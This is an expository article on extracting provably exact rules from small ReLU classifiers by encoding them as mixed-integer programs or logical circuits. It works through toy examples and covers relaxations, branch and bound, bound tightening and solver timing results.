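# Extracting exact rules from small neural networks by translating them into mixed-integer programs and logical circuits

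## What counts as a rule extracted from a neural network?

Rule extraction means describing a trained neural network with statements of the form "if the input is like this, the output is like that". Researchers have worked on it since the late 1980s, mainly because a network is a long list of numbers that is hard to interpret. Most extracted rules only approximate the network. But researchers can translate a small network exactly into a set of linear constraints or a logical circuit. A computer can then prove that a rule holds for every input in a stated range, or find an input that breaks it.

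The networks in question are mostly feedforward classifiers. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) describes such a network as a sequence of layers made of simple units. Each unit multiplies every output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function σ to the total. A unit with weights w and bias b therefore computes σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of the previous layer's outputs. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error on labelled examples, and afterwards they stay fixed. The most common σ today is max{0, u}, which returns u if u is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that uses this function is called a ReLU unit. Without the bend at zero, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single linear formula. The last layer has one unit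 per class, each of which outputs a score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

Much of the work on exact rules uses images of handwritten digits, with ten classes from 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits* has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 × 28 greyscale pixels. The older USPS set has 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images, taken from envelopes that the U.S. Postal Service scanned. Its images are only 16 × 16 pixels, which makes it useful for methods that scale poorly with input size.

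### Four types of rule

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a statement φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), where x is the input, N(x) is the network's output, φ is a condition on the input alone and ψ is a condition on the output alone. The rule holds if every input that meets φ gives an output that meets ψ. A single counterexample, meaning an input that meets φ but whose output fails ψ, refutes the rule.

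A toy classifier makes this easier to follow. Suppose an "image" has three pixels a, b and c, each between 0 (white) and 1 (black). There is one ReLU unit, h = max{0, a + b + c − 1}. The score for "dark" is 2h and the score for "light" is always 1, so the prediction is "dark" exactly when a + b + c is more than 1.5. Wurm's types of rule then look like this:

| Type | Form of the condition | A rule that holds for the toy classifier |
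|---|---|---|
| Propositional | Limits on single inputs | If a ≥ 0.8 and b ≥ 0.8, then dark |
| Oblique | Limits on weighted sums of inputs | If a + b ≥ 1.6, then dark |
| M-of-N | At least, exactly or at most M of N listed conditions hold | If at least 2 of a ≥ 0.8, b ≥ 0.8, c ≥ 0.8 hold, then dark |
| Monotonicity | A comparison of two inputs | If an image is dark, so is any image at least as black in every pixel |

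The first three types of rule are increasingly general. A limit on one input is a limit on a weighted sum in which all the other weights are zero, and an oblique rule is an M-of-N rule with only one condition. M-of-N rules are useful because they are short. For example, "at least 5 of these 10" replaces 252 separate combinations. Wurm uses monotonicity rules to make precise the vaguer statements in the literature, such as "if this input is big, the output is big". These rules involve two inputs at once, but Wurm reduces them to ordinary rules by treating two side-by-side copies of the network as one larger network.

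Wurm gives four criteria for a good set of rules. Every rule should be correct on every input, some rule should determine the output for each input, the rules should be few and short, and the algorithm that finds them should take little compute. The toy classifier can meet all four with one oblique rule for sums above 1.5 and another for the rest. Propositional rules alone cannot, because each covers a box-shaped region, while the boundary between dark and light is a slanted plane. Any finite number of boxes leaves some gap next to the plane, and shrinking that gap requires more rules.

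Rules are more limited in describing a network's scores than its predicted class. Wurm proves that a finite set of propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules can determine a ReLU network's numerical output everywhere only if that output is constant. Roughly, if the output varies at all, there is a small box of inputs where it slopes and where each rule's condition is either met throughout or met nowhere. A second network can shift points slightly within that box and then apply the first network. Its outputs there are all values that the first network already produces in the box, so it satisfies every rule but computes a different function. Exact rules therefore usually describe a network's class decisions or ranges of its scores.

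### Agreement on samples and proof

The usual measure of an extracted rule set is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, distinguish this from accuracy, which is agreement with the true labels. A rule set can have perfect fidelity without perfect accuracy. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, trains networks whose weights settle at −1, 0 or 1, so that suitable units compute exactly the "and", "or" and "not" of a logic with truth values between 0 and 1. On MONK-3, a small benchmark puzzle, the resulting formula describes the network exactly but gets only 97.2% of the cases right. Wurm notes, however, that "fidelity" often refers to agreement with the training data and not with the network.

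In practice, researchers estimate fidelity on a sample, typically the test set, which can miss a rule's failures. For the toy classifier, the rule "if a ≥ 0.7 and b ≥ 0.7, then dark" is false, because with a = b = 0.7 and c = 0 the sum is 1.4 and the prediction is "light". But the rule fails on only about one in 540 of the inputs that meet its condition, so someone who tries 100 such inputs at random will see no failure about 83% of the time. The version with 0.8 needs no sampling, because a one-line proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs that meet its condition. If a and b are both at least 0.8, then h is at least 0.6, so the "dark" score is at least 1.2, which is greater than 1 whatever c is.

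With real images, the sample is a much smaller fraction of the possible inputs. Even if every MNIST pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10^236 possible images, and the test set has 10,000. The sample is also not random, since it contains only handwritten digits.

High overall fidelity can hide poor agreement on the most informative examples. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extracted M-of-N rules from networks that classify DNA sequences. On the training examples, the rules matched the network 93% of the time in one task and 99% in the other. On the examples that the network got wrong, the match fell to 31% and 10%, respectively. The network made few errors, so these examples barely affected the overall match, but the rules would have been of very little help to someone studying those errors.

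A sampled fidelity of 99% is still probably fine if the inputs in use will resemble the sample and an occasional mismatch is harmless. Proof is worth the effort when mismatches are rare but harmful, or when someone may deliberately look for them. However, a proof covers only one network over one stated range of inputs, and it does not show that the network's answer is right.

### Rule extraction before 2017

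El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first extraction method to 1988. They found many papers from the 1990s, then a decline, which they attribute to fading interest in neural networks, and a recent revival. Their review covers 81 methods, most of which either work unit by unit ("decompositional") or treat the network as a black box ("pedagogical").

The simplest unit-by-unit method searches for every set of incoming links whose combined weights are enough to switch a unit on, and writes each set as a rule. A unit with n on/off inputs has up to 2^n such sets, so in practice researchers had to cut the search short. Towell and Shavlik's version still produced more than 300 rules for each DNA task. Their M-of-N method avoids most of the search by grouping links with similar weights. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, by Towell and Shavlik, gives the example of a unit with seven inputs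 that switches on when the total passes 10.9. Inputs A, C and F have weights near 6.1, and the other four have weights near 1.1. One large weight plus all four small ones total only 10.5, while two large weights total 12.2. The four small weights therefore never affect the result, and the rule for the unit is "2 of {A, C, F}".

The method assumes that each weight can be replaced by its group's average and that every unit is either fully on or fully off, although the units of the time used a smooth S-shaped function. It also assumes that the hidden units have a known meaning, which they had here because Towell and Shavlik built the starting network from textbook biology rules. They acknowledged that, short of copying a unit outright, they saw no way to limit how the extracted rules might differ from the network.

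The black-box approach drops these assumptions. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, use the network only to label inputs. Their algorithm, TREPAN, grows a decision tree, a flowchart of questions that ends in a class. It examines at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question, and if the training data run short, it generates new inputs and has the network label them. A branch stops growing when, with high statistical confidence, nearly all the inputs that reach it belong to one class. On four datasets, with trees of at most 15 questions, fidelity on the test set ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The method works on classifiers of any architecture, but it can give only a statistical estimate.

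The closest predecessor of today's exact methods is the mid-1990s technique in Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, which aims to prove rules about ordinary networks with S-shaped units. The method gives each unit an interval in which its output must lie. To check the rule "if the input is in this box, the class is C", it assumes that the input is in the box but the class is not C. It then narrows the intervals one layer at a time, forwards and backwards, using linear programming, the standard technique for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints. If the constraints become contradictory, no counterexample exists and the rule is proved. If they don't, the rule may still be true, because the method handles each layer separately and loses track of how the layers constrain one another.

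Thrun tried this on a network with five hidden units that modelled a robot arm, looking for rules about which joint positions would keep the arm clear of the table. Starting from a single position, the method enlarged the box around it for as long as it could prove the rule held. One rule needed only upper limits on two of the five joint angles and covered 17.1% of all positions. According to Thrun's results table, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. (The text of the paper also says that 11 rules cover more than half, which does not fit the table.) As in the toy example, covering more of the space takes many more rules, though the boundary here is curved rather than a slanted plane. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rule sets would ever exist for arbitrary networks: "Neural networks are their own best description". Thrun's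 paper is a clear exception to Wurm's statement that nobody, to the author's knowledge, had attempted to verify extracted rules before 2025.

Deeper networks made rule extraction harder. In *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, Hailesilassie (2016) compared 14 algorithms and found only one designed for deep networks. Later methods reached high fidelity on deep networks, but according to *CGXplain* (2023), they often produce thousands of rules, too many to make the network easier to understand.

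### The turn to solvers

From about 2017, researchers increasingly gave the whole network to a general-purpose solver for optimisation or logic problems. The switch to ReLU units had made this natural. Finitely many linear constraints cannot describe an S-shaped curve exactly, but a ReLU unit is either on or off, and it is linear in each mode. Once the activation pattern (which units are on and which are off) is fixed, the entire network is a linear formula. A solver can handle all the patterns without trying them one by one, although no known method is fast on every network. It also keeps the layers connected, which Thrun's method did not. The older techniques are still useful for suggesting rules. *Prophecy* (2025), for example, finds candidate rules with decision trees and passes them to a solver called Marabou for proof.

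The solver's input depends on the translation. In an optimisation model, each ReLU unit has a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and linear constraints link these variables to the network's weights. The result is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can search it for an input that breaks a rule or, as Huchette and colleagues point out, compute the full range of values that a unit can take.

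Translation into a logical circuit suits networks whose inputs are on/off pixels. Each unit becomes a combination of "and", "or" and "not", and so does the whole classifier. In a suitable form, the circuit can be used for tasks that are hard with an optimisation model, such as counting the possible images that the network would classify as a 3.

Some networks read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry an internal state from step to step. Their inputs can have any length, so no fixed list of constraints covers every input. A rule extracted from such a network should be a program or a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) that gives the same output as the network on every sequence.

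## How is a trained classifier written as a mixed-integer program?

To write a trained classifier as a mixed-integer program, one creates a variable for each pixel and each unit's output, and enters the trained weights and biases as constants. This makes the weighted sums linear, so only the switch in each ReLU unit between outputting zero and outputting its input needs a 0/1 variable.

*Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti and Jo, 2017) and *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) both show how to translate a trained network into a mixed-integer program, and both apply the translation to classifiers of handwritten digits. Fischetti and Jo note that another group had independently used a similar model to count the linear pieces of a network.

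A network with two input pixels is enough to show the whole procedure. The pixels x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, the two ReLU units are h1 = max{0, x1 − x2} and h2 = max{0, x2 − x1}, and the output is y = h1 + h2. The network classifies an image as "different" if y is at least 0.6 and "same" otherwise. For the image (0.9, 0.2), h1 is 0.7 and h2 is 0, so y is 0.7 and the class is "different". The rule to test is "if x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6, then same". The translation handles one unit at a time, without using the fact that y is the gap between the two pixels.

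### One ReLU unit

Let z be a unit's weighted input sum, including the bias, and let h = max{0, z} be its output. The translation needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on z that hold for every input under consideration. The quickest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which adds the terms' smallest possible values to get l and their largest possible values to get u. For x1 − x2, this gives l = 0 − 1 = −1 and u = 1 − 0 = 1.

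If u is zero or less, the unit is always off and h = 0. If l is zero or more, the unit is always on and h = z. In both cases the unit is stable, and one linear equation describes it. An unstable unit can be either on or off, so it needs a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Suppose a = 0. The third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, which together with the first gives h = 0. The second then requires z ≤ 0, so this case is possible only when the unit should be off. The fourth becomes h ≤ z − l, which has no effect because z is never below l.

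If a = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with the second gives h = z. The first then requires z ≥ 0, and the third becomes h ≤ u, which has no effect. If z = 0, both values of a are possible, but h is 0 either way. The constraints therefore allow exactly one output for every z, the one the network computes.

The limits have to be correct. If u were set to 0.5 for a unit whose sum can reach 1, the constraints would exclude some real inputs, and a "proof" could miss a counterexample among them. Limits that are too wide are safe but make the problem harder to solve. This is why gamma-opt's software guide *Neural Networks* calls for a lower and an upper bound on every input and guarantees the same output as the network only within those ranges.

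Fischetti and Jo write the unit slightly differently. They split z into a positive part h and a negative part s, so that z = h − s, with h and s both at least zero. This does not determine h and s, because 0.7 could be 0.7 − 0 or 0.9 − 0.2. They therefore add a 0/1 variable and require s to be zero if the unit is on and h to be zero if it is off. Many solvers accept such if-then conditions directly and can turn them into inequalities. Replacing s with h − z in those inequalities gives the four constraints above.

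In the model of a whole network, each layer's outputs appear in the next layer's weighted sums. Fixing the pixel values fixes every other variable, except the 0/1 variable of a unit whose sum is exactly zero. Fischetti and Jo note that any image in the allowed range extends to a valid solution of the basic model, so a fast approximate method can supply a starting point for the solver to improve. However, an arbitrary choice of on/off values may not correspond to any image. In the two-pixel network, both units can be "on" only if x1 ≥ x2 and x2 ≥ x1, which means the pixels are equal.

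### Pooling, convolution and normalisation

Image classifiers often contain max pooling, which replaces a small group of values with the largest one. Let the values be v1 to vm, with limits l_i and u_i on each, and let p be the result. Tjeng and colleagues give every value its own 0/1 variable a_i, which marks the value that the pooling step selects. The constraints are:

- p ≥ v_i for every i
- p ≤ v_i + (1 − a_i)(U_i − l_i) for every i, where U_i is the largest upper limit among the other values
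- the a_i add up to 1

For the selected value, a_i is 1, so p ≤ v_i and p ≥ v_i, which means p equals v_i. Since p is at least as large as every other value, v_i is the maximum. For the other values, a_i is 0 and the upper limit on p is at least U_i, which p cannot exceed anyway.

Bounds on the inputs to a maximum can rule some of them out before the solver starts. If four inputs lie in the ranges 0 to 0.3, 0.4 to 0.9, 0.2 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.35, the maximum is at least 0.4. The first and last inputs are always below that, so only the second and third can be the maximum.

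Several other common layers need no 0/1 variables because they are linear. A convolution moves a small grid of weights across the image, and each output is a weighted sum of one patch. Average pooling is a sum divided by a constant. Batch normalisation rescales values using a mean and a measure of spread. During training, these are computed from the current batch and so depend on the inputs. At evaluation time they are stored constants, so the layer only multiplies by one number and adds another. Shortcut connections, which add an earlier layer's output to a later one, are also linear.

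Many classifiers end with a softmax, which uses exponentials to turn the scores into probabilities. Linear constraints cannot express this exactly, but the softmax can be left out when the question is only about the predicted class. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the class with the highest score also has the highest probability. The worked example in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a tutorial from the commercial solver company Gurobi, removes the softmax for this reason.

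### Testing a rule

To test a rule, one adds its condition and the opposite of its conclusion to the translated network. If a solution exists, its pixel values are a counterexample; otherwise, the rule holds for every input in the range. Tjeng and colleagues require both parts of the rule to be expressible as linear constraints joined by "and" or "or". With ten digit classes, for instance, the conclusion "the class is 3" fails if any of the other nine scores is higher than the score for 3. One can check these nine possibilities separately, or all at once by applying the encoding for a maximum to the nine scores.

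Another way to do the same test is to maximise the quantity that would break the rule. For the two-pixel rule, the program is:

- maximise h1 + h2
- with x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6
- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 − x2, h1 ≤ a1, h1 ≤ x1 − x2 + (1 − a1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x2 − x1, h2 ≤ a2, h2 ≤ x2 − x1 + (1 − a2)
- a1 and a2 each equal to 0 or 1

If the maximum is below 0.6, the rule is true.

A solver usually starts with the relaxation, in which a1 and a2 can take any value between 0 and 1. This is an ordinary linear program, which can be solved quickly. Every solution allowed in the original problem is also allowed in the relaxation, so the relaxation's maximum is at least as high as the original's. A relaxed maximum below 0.6 would therefore prove that the original maximum is also below 0.6.

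Here the relaxation's maximum is 1, which is too loose to settle the question. With x1 = x2 = 0.8 and a1 = a2 = 0.5, the constraints allow h1 = h2 = 0.5, although the real network outputs 0 for that image. The relaxation lets h be as high as u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line joining the unit's outputs at z = l and z = u. This upper limit is (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 for h1 and (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 for h2, and the two add up to 1 for any pixel values.

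Going through the on/off cases settles the matter:

| a1 | a2 | What the constraints require | Largest y when x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x1 = x2 and y = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | x1 ≥ x2 and y = x1 − x2 | 0.4, at (1, 0.6) |
| 0 | 1 | x2 ≥ x1 and y = x2 − x1 | 0.4, at (0.6, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | x1 = x2 and y = 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 0.4, so the rule holds. Each row is a small linear program, but the number of rows doubles with every unstable unit. The 24 hidden units in Fischetti and Jo's smallest digit classifier would give 16.8 million rows if all were unstable. Solvers avoid examining most of them.

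### Making the relaxation tighter

The two-pixel rule can also be proved without splitting into cases. The limits of −1 and 1 were based only on the pixel ranges, not on the rule's condition that x1 + x2 is at least 1.6. Since neither pixel exceeds 1, this condition means that both are at least 0.6, so their difference lies between −0.4 and 0.4. With these limits, the relaxation allows h1 up to (x1 − x2 + 0.4)/2 and h2 up to (x2 − x1 + 0.4)/2. These upper limits add up to 0.4, so the relaxation alone proves the rule.

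Better constraints can achieve the same result with the original limits. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, show that the four constraints give the tightest possible relaxation of a ReLU unit with a single input. They are often loose for a weighted sum of several inputs, because they depend only on the total and not on which inputs produced it. In the two-pixel network, h1 cannot exceed 1 − x2, because x1 is at most 1, and h2 likewise cannot exceed 1 − x1. The relaxation with limits of −1 and 1 does not include these bounds. Adding them gives y ≤ 2 − (x1 + x2), which is at most 0.4 when the pixels sum to at least 1.6.

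With more inputs, the relaxation can be much further off. Anderson and colleagues consider a unit that adds up many inputs, each within the same range on either side of zero. Suppose there are 784 inputs, each allowed to range from −1 to 1. If their values alternate between 1 and −1, the sum is 0. The tightest possible relaxation also gives an output of 0, but the usual one allows 392.

Their stronger formulation gives the tightest relaxation of each unit, but one version needs extra copies of every unit's inputs, so a single first-layer unit in a 28 × 28 digit classifier adds hundreds of variables. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that combining these relaxations still doesn't give the tightest relaxation of the whole network, and that the larger model may perform worse in practice. Anderson and colleagues also give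 a version without the copies, in which the solver adds an inequality only when the current relaxed solution violates it.

### Other questions to ask of the same model

Once the network is in this form, a new question only needs different constraints or a different objective:

| Question | Added constraints | Objective | Answer for the two-pixel network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a sum of at least 1.6 force "same"? | x1 + x2 ≥ 1.6 | Maximise y | Yes, the maximum is 0.4 |
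| Which "different" image is nearest to (0.6, 0.4)? | y ≥ 0.6, and each pixel changes by at most d | Minimise d | (0.8, 0.2), with d = 0.2 |
| Which image maximises h1? | None | Maximise h1 | (1, 0), with h1 = 1 |
| Above what sum is the class always "same"? | y ≥ 0.6 | Maximise x1 + x2 | 1.4, reached at (1, 0.4) |

The query for the nearest input with another label fits the model only if the distance is linear. Limiting the change in a pixel takes two constraints, one for an increase and one for a decrease. The answer also guarantees that no image that differs from (0.6, 0.4) by less than 0.2 in each pixel is labeled "different".

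The choice of distance affects which image counts as nearest. Fischetti and Jo minimise the total change over all pixels. In the example, the smallest total is 0.4, reached by changing only x1, from 0.6 to 1. Minimising the total can therefore change a few pixels by a large amount, while a limit on each pixel spreads the change out. Fischetti and Jo can also minimise the total while allowing no pixel to change by more than 0.2. They also require the wrong digit's score to be at least 20% higher than any other, which rules out near-ties.

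Often we only need to know whether any counterexample exists within a given distance. Gurobi's tutorial takes an MNIST image that a network with two layers of 50 ReLU units classifies as a 4, and lets the total pixel change be at most 5. The solver maximizes the score for 9 minus the score for 4. A positive difference shows that some allowed change makes the network score 9 above 4, and an upper bound below zero would prove that none does. The first relaxation gives an upper bound of about 3,112, which is too loose to be useful. The solver eventually finds an image with a difference of 1.84, which the network classifies as a 9, and stops. The upper bound is still about 59 at that point, so 1.84 may not be the maximum.

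**Maximising a hidden unit.** This query finds the input to which a unit responds most strongly. The usual alternative starts from some image and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the unit's output, which can end at a local maximum. According to Fischetti and Jo, a preliminary version of such a method often failed to find any input that switched the unit on. In the two-pixel network, for example, if x1 is smaller than x2, then h1 is 0 and stays at 0 after any small change, so the method has no upward direction to follow. The mixed-integer program doesn't need such a direction, and it can also show that a unit never switches on, in which case its maximum is 0.

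To find the weakest condition that forces a class, one searches for the most extreme input outside that class. The largest sum that a "different" image can have is 1.4, so every image with a larger sum is "same". The threshold cannot be lower, because (1, 0.4) has a sum of exactly 1.4 and is "different". The tested rule, which used a threshold of 1.6, was therefore true but stricter than necessary.

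*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) applies the same idea to the network's confidence. For a given class and a given type of change to the image, the query finds the highest confidence at which the change can still alter the prediction. Any input that the network assigns to the class with greater confidence is safe from that change.

Such a threshold is the best only among rules of its own form, and it can miss much of the class. In the two-pixel network, images with a sum above 1.4 make up about 21% of all "same" images by area. Minimising the sum instead of maximising it shows that any sum below 0.6 also forces "same", and the two rules together cover 43%. The complete set of "same" images is the diagonal band where the pixels differ by less than 0.6. For realistic networks, *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) treats computing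 the exact set of inputs that lead to a given output as intractable. Its method computes simpler regions that either lie entirely inside the set or entirely contain it. An inner region gives a rule that forces the class, and the class cannot occur outside an outer region.

We can test whether some of the pixels force the prediction by fixing them and leaving the others free. For example, if x1 is 0.5, y cannot exceed 0.5 whatever x2 is, so the first pixel alone forces "same". Vidal and Ferry describe how a series of such tests can find a set of features that forces the prediction, but would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

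### Why training needs a different model

In all of these queries, the weights are known and the pixels are unknown, whereas training has to find the weights from given images. The weighted sums in the first layer would still be linear, because each unknown weight multiplies a known pixel value. But the next layer multiplies unknown weights by outputs that are also unknown. If the output of the two-pixel network were c1·h1 + c2·h2, with all the weights unknown, c1·h1 would be a product of two variables, which a linear constraint cannot contain.

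The model would also be very large. Each training example needs its own copy of the unit variables, because a unit may be on for one image and off for another. With 24 hidden ReLU units and the 60,000 MNIST training images, the model could have 1.44 million 0/1 variables.

Fischetti and Jo doubt that an exact optimum is desirable in training, because weights that provably fit the training examples best may do worse on new ones. The purpose of a query, by contrast, is to find out what this particular network does, including any odd behaviour. Some researchers train networks with mixed-integer programs, especially binarised networks, whose weights can take only two values. Vidal and Ferry report that these approaches are still limited to networks far smaller than ordinary training can handle.

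### Software that does the translation

Several open-source packages now generate the variables and constraints from a trained network. Dowson, Parker and Bent (2025), in *MathOptAI.jl*, compare five of them. All five can handle ordinary fully connected layers with ReLU units, but they differ in other respects:

| Package | Language | Solvers | Convolution and max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathOptAI.jl | Julia | Many | Yes |
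| OMLT | Python | Many | Yes |
| GAMSPy | Python | Many | Yes |
| gurobi-machinelearning | Python | Gurobi | No |
| PySCIPOpt-ML | Python | SCIP | No |

GAMSPy and gurobi-machinelearning are open source but depend on commercial products. Version 1.0 of MathOptAI.jl came out in August 2026. In the announcement, *MathOptAI.jl v1.0 is released*, Dowson, Kof and Parker (2026) add a network with 784 inputs, 32 ReLU units and 10 outputs to an optimisation model in five lines of code.

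Some options in these packages don't lead to a proof. By default, MathOptAI.jl keeps each ReLU unit as a nonlinear max function, so the user has to select a different setting for a mixed-integer linear solver. Its "gray-box" option can handle networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, but it gives the solver only the network's outputs and slopes at the points it tries. The solver can use these to search for a good input nearby, but it can't show that no better one exists anywhere.

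Even when the translation is exact on paper, solvers use rounded arithmetic. By default, Gurobi lets a solution violate a constraint by up to a millionth, and according to its tutorial, it ignores coefficients smaller than 10^−13. This makes no practical difference to the two-pixel rule, where the maximum of 0.4 is well below 0.6, but it can matter at the boundary between classes. An image is "same" only if y is strictly below 0.6, and the solver cannot distinguish "below 0.6" from "at most 0.6". Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Formulations* describes the same problem for decision trees, where adding a small gap on one side of the boundary separates the cases but excludes any inputs inside the gap. A simple precaution is to run every counterexample through the original network and be wary of a proof that depends on a margin of about a millionth.

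## How does a solver find the answer, and what makes it slow?

Solvers for mixed-integer programs use branch and bound, which splits a query into cases, calculates a limit on the best possible result in each case, and drops a case once its limit shows that the case can't change the answer. The time this takes depends mainly on how many ReLU units are unstable and how close the limits are to the true values.

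### Branch and bound, step by step

The two-pixel rule from the previous section is small enough to follow by hand. The network's output y is the gap between the pixels, and the rule holds if y stays below 0.6 whenever the pixels add up to at least 1.6. The solver maximises y under that condition:

1. It solves the relaxation, whose maximum is 1, as before.
2. It runs the pixels from the relaxed solution, (0.8, 0.8), through the real network and gets y = 0. A result of 0.6 or more would have been a counterexample, and the search would have ended there.
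3. It picks a variable with a fractional value, here a1 = 0.5, and splits the problem in two. With a1 = 1, the relaxation's maximum is 0.7, at the image (1, 0.6), where the real y is 0.4. With a1 = 0, it is also 0.7, at (0.6, 1).
4. Since 0.7 is not below 0.6, it splits both cases again on a2. The four new maximums are 0.4, 0, 0 and 0.4. All are below 0.6, so the rule holds.

That took seven linear programs, more work than checking the four on/off combinations directly. The method saves work when it can drop a case early. If the rule had only required y to stay below 0.75, the search would have ended after step 3. In a network with 50 unstable units, dropping a case after 10 splits avoids checking about a trillion combinations.

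Recalculating the units' limits after each split also reduces the solver's work. Setting a1 = 1 means x1 is at least x2, so the second unit must be off and y equals x1 − x2, which is at most 0.4. The solver then doesn't need the second round of splitting and has to solve only three linear programs.

To find an exact maximum, the solver tracks the highest real output found so far and the highest upper limit among the remaining cases, and stops when the two are equal. In the worst case, it has to examine every on/off combination, and a later section explains why no known method always avoids this.

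### Tightening the bounds first

Narrower limits on a unit's weighted sum tighten the relaxation and can show that the unit is stable. Interval arithmetic finds limits with very little computation, but it doesn't account for units sharing the same inputs. In the two-pixel network, each hidden unit can reach 1, so interval arithmetic gives y an upper limit of 2. The true maximum over all images is 1, because the two units are never both on.

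Fischetti and Jo get better limits by solving small mixed-integer programs, working through the network one layer at a time. For each unit, they leave out the rest of its layer and all later layers, then calculate how far the unit's sum can rise above zero and how far it can fall below. If a program runs for more than five minutes, they use the best limit the solver has proved by then. The limits hold for every possible image, so they can be reused for all later queries about that network.

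They tested this on digit classifiers by asking for the smallest total pixel change that would turn a given digit into a particular wrong one. Each network had 100 queries, with a limit of 300 seconds per query on a laptop:

| Hidden units | Solved without tightening | Solved with tightening | Mean time without (s) | Mean time with (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 46 | 64% | 100% | 158.5 | 12.1 |
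| 48 | 97% | 100% | 48.2 | 7.5 |
| 54 | 24% | 98% | 263.0 | 43.9 |
| 70 | 7% | 67% | 290.9 | 171.1 |

Unfinished queries count as 300 seconds, so the averages for the larger networks are too low. The averages also exclude the time spent on tightening. The 70-unit network needs 140 small programs, which could take almost 12 hours if each ran for the full five minutes. Few did, but networks of 104 and 186 units still took an hour or more. Tightening is worth the time for hundreds of queries, but not for one.

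Tjeng and colleagues spend less time on bounds. They start with interval arithmetic and solve linear programs only for units that still appear unstable, since narrower limits on a stable unit make no difference to the model. They also calculate the limits only for the images that the query allows. To measure what each choice contributed, they removed one at a time and asked whether changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could alter the prediction of a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLU units:

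| Version | Computing bounds (s) | Search (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 |
| Linear programs for every unit from the start | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 |
| Limits calculated over all possible images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 |
| Same limit above and below zero | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 |

In the last version, a unit whose sum lies between −10 and 0.5 gets limits of −10 and 10. This simplification, which three earlier verifiers also used, made the method about 1,300 times slower. Almost all the extra time went into computing bounds, probably because loose limits in one layer make the linear programs for the next layers harder.

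All of these times come from 2017-era solvers on modest machines and would be shorter today. Vidal and Ferry report that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. However, if the work doubles with each unstable unit, a solver a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more units in the same time.

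### Unstable units matter more than size

Tjeng and colleagues' results for five digit classifiers show how little the total number of units tells us. The queries again allow changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and the figures are averages per image:

| ReLU units | Unstable units | Wrong classes ruled out by bounds | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 55 | 4.8 of 9 | 3.7 |
| 500 | 298 | 0 of 9 | 312 |
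| 4,804 (network A) | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 |
| 4,804 (network B) | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 136 |
| 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 9 | 46 |

The solver is slowest on the second-smallest network. Networks A and B have the same architecture, but B has 4.5 times as many unstable units and takes 39 times as long to solve. For network A, the solver settled more than 95% of the images without splitting on any unit.

The number of unstable units also only partly explains the solving time. One network that classifies small colour photographs had 107,496 units, about 1,900 of them unstable, yet the solver took only 15 seconds per image on average. Bounds alone ruled out about seven of the nine wrong classes, and more than half of the images needed no splitting.

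All of these networks were trained to resist small changes to the image. Network A was trained to minimise a calculated upper limit on the worst-case error, which tends to make units stable near the training images. Network B was trained on deliberately altered images, which had less of this effect. An ordinary network would probably have more unstable units than either, so the result for 48,064 units does not show that a solver can handle every network of that size.

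### Why local queries scale and global ones do not

A local query allows only inputs close to a given example, so many units cannot switch between on and off. For example, a unit might have no bias, positive weights that add up to 10, and negative weights that add up to −10. Over all images with pixels between 0 and 1, its sum ranges from −10 to 10. If the sum is 5 for the given image, changing each pixel by up to 0.1 moves the sum by at most 2. It stays between 3 and 7, so the unit is always on.

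In a global query, a unit is stable only if it is on for every possible image or off for every possible image. If every unit were stable, the network would be a single linear formula, so the unstable units are exactly the ones that make it more capable than that. Better bounds can find the remaining stable units, but they can't remove the units the network uses to treat different images differently.

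The third row of Tjeng and colleagues' timing table shows part of this extra time. The query was still local, but the limits came from all possible images. The search took about 56 seconds instead of 0.08, and the average number of linear programs rose from 2 to 650. The table leaves out the time spent computing the global limits beforehand, which was about an hour. Even widening a local query slightly can matter. For network A, which was trained against changes of 0.1, the number of unstable units rises sharply once the allowed change passes 0.102.

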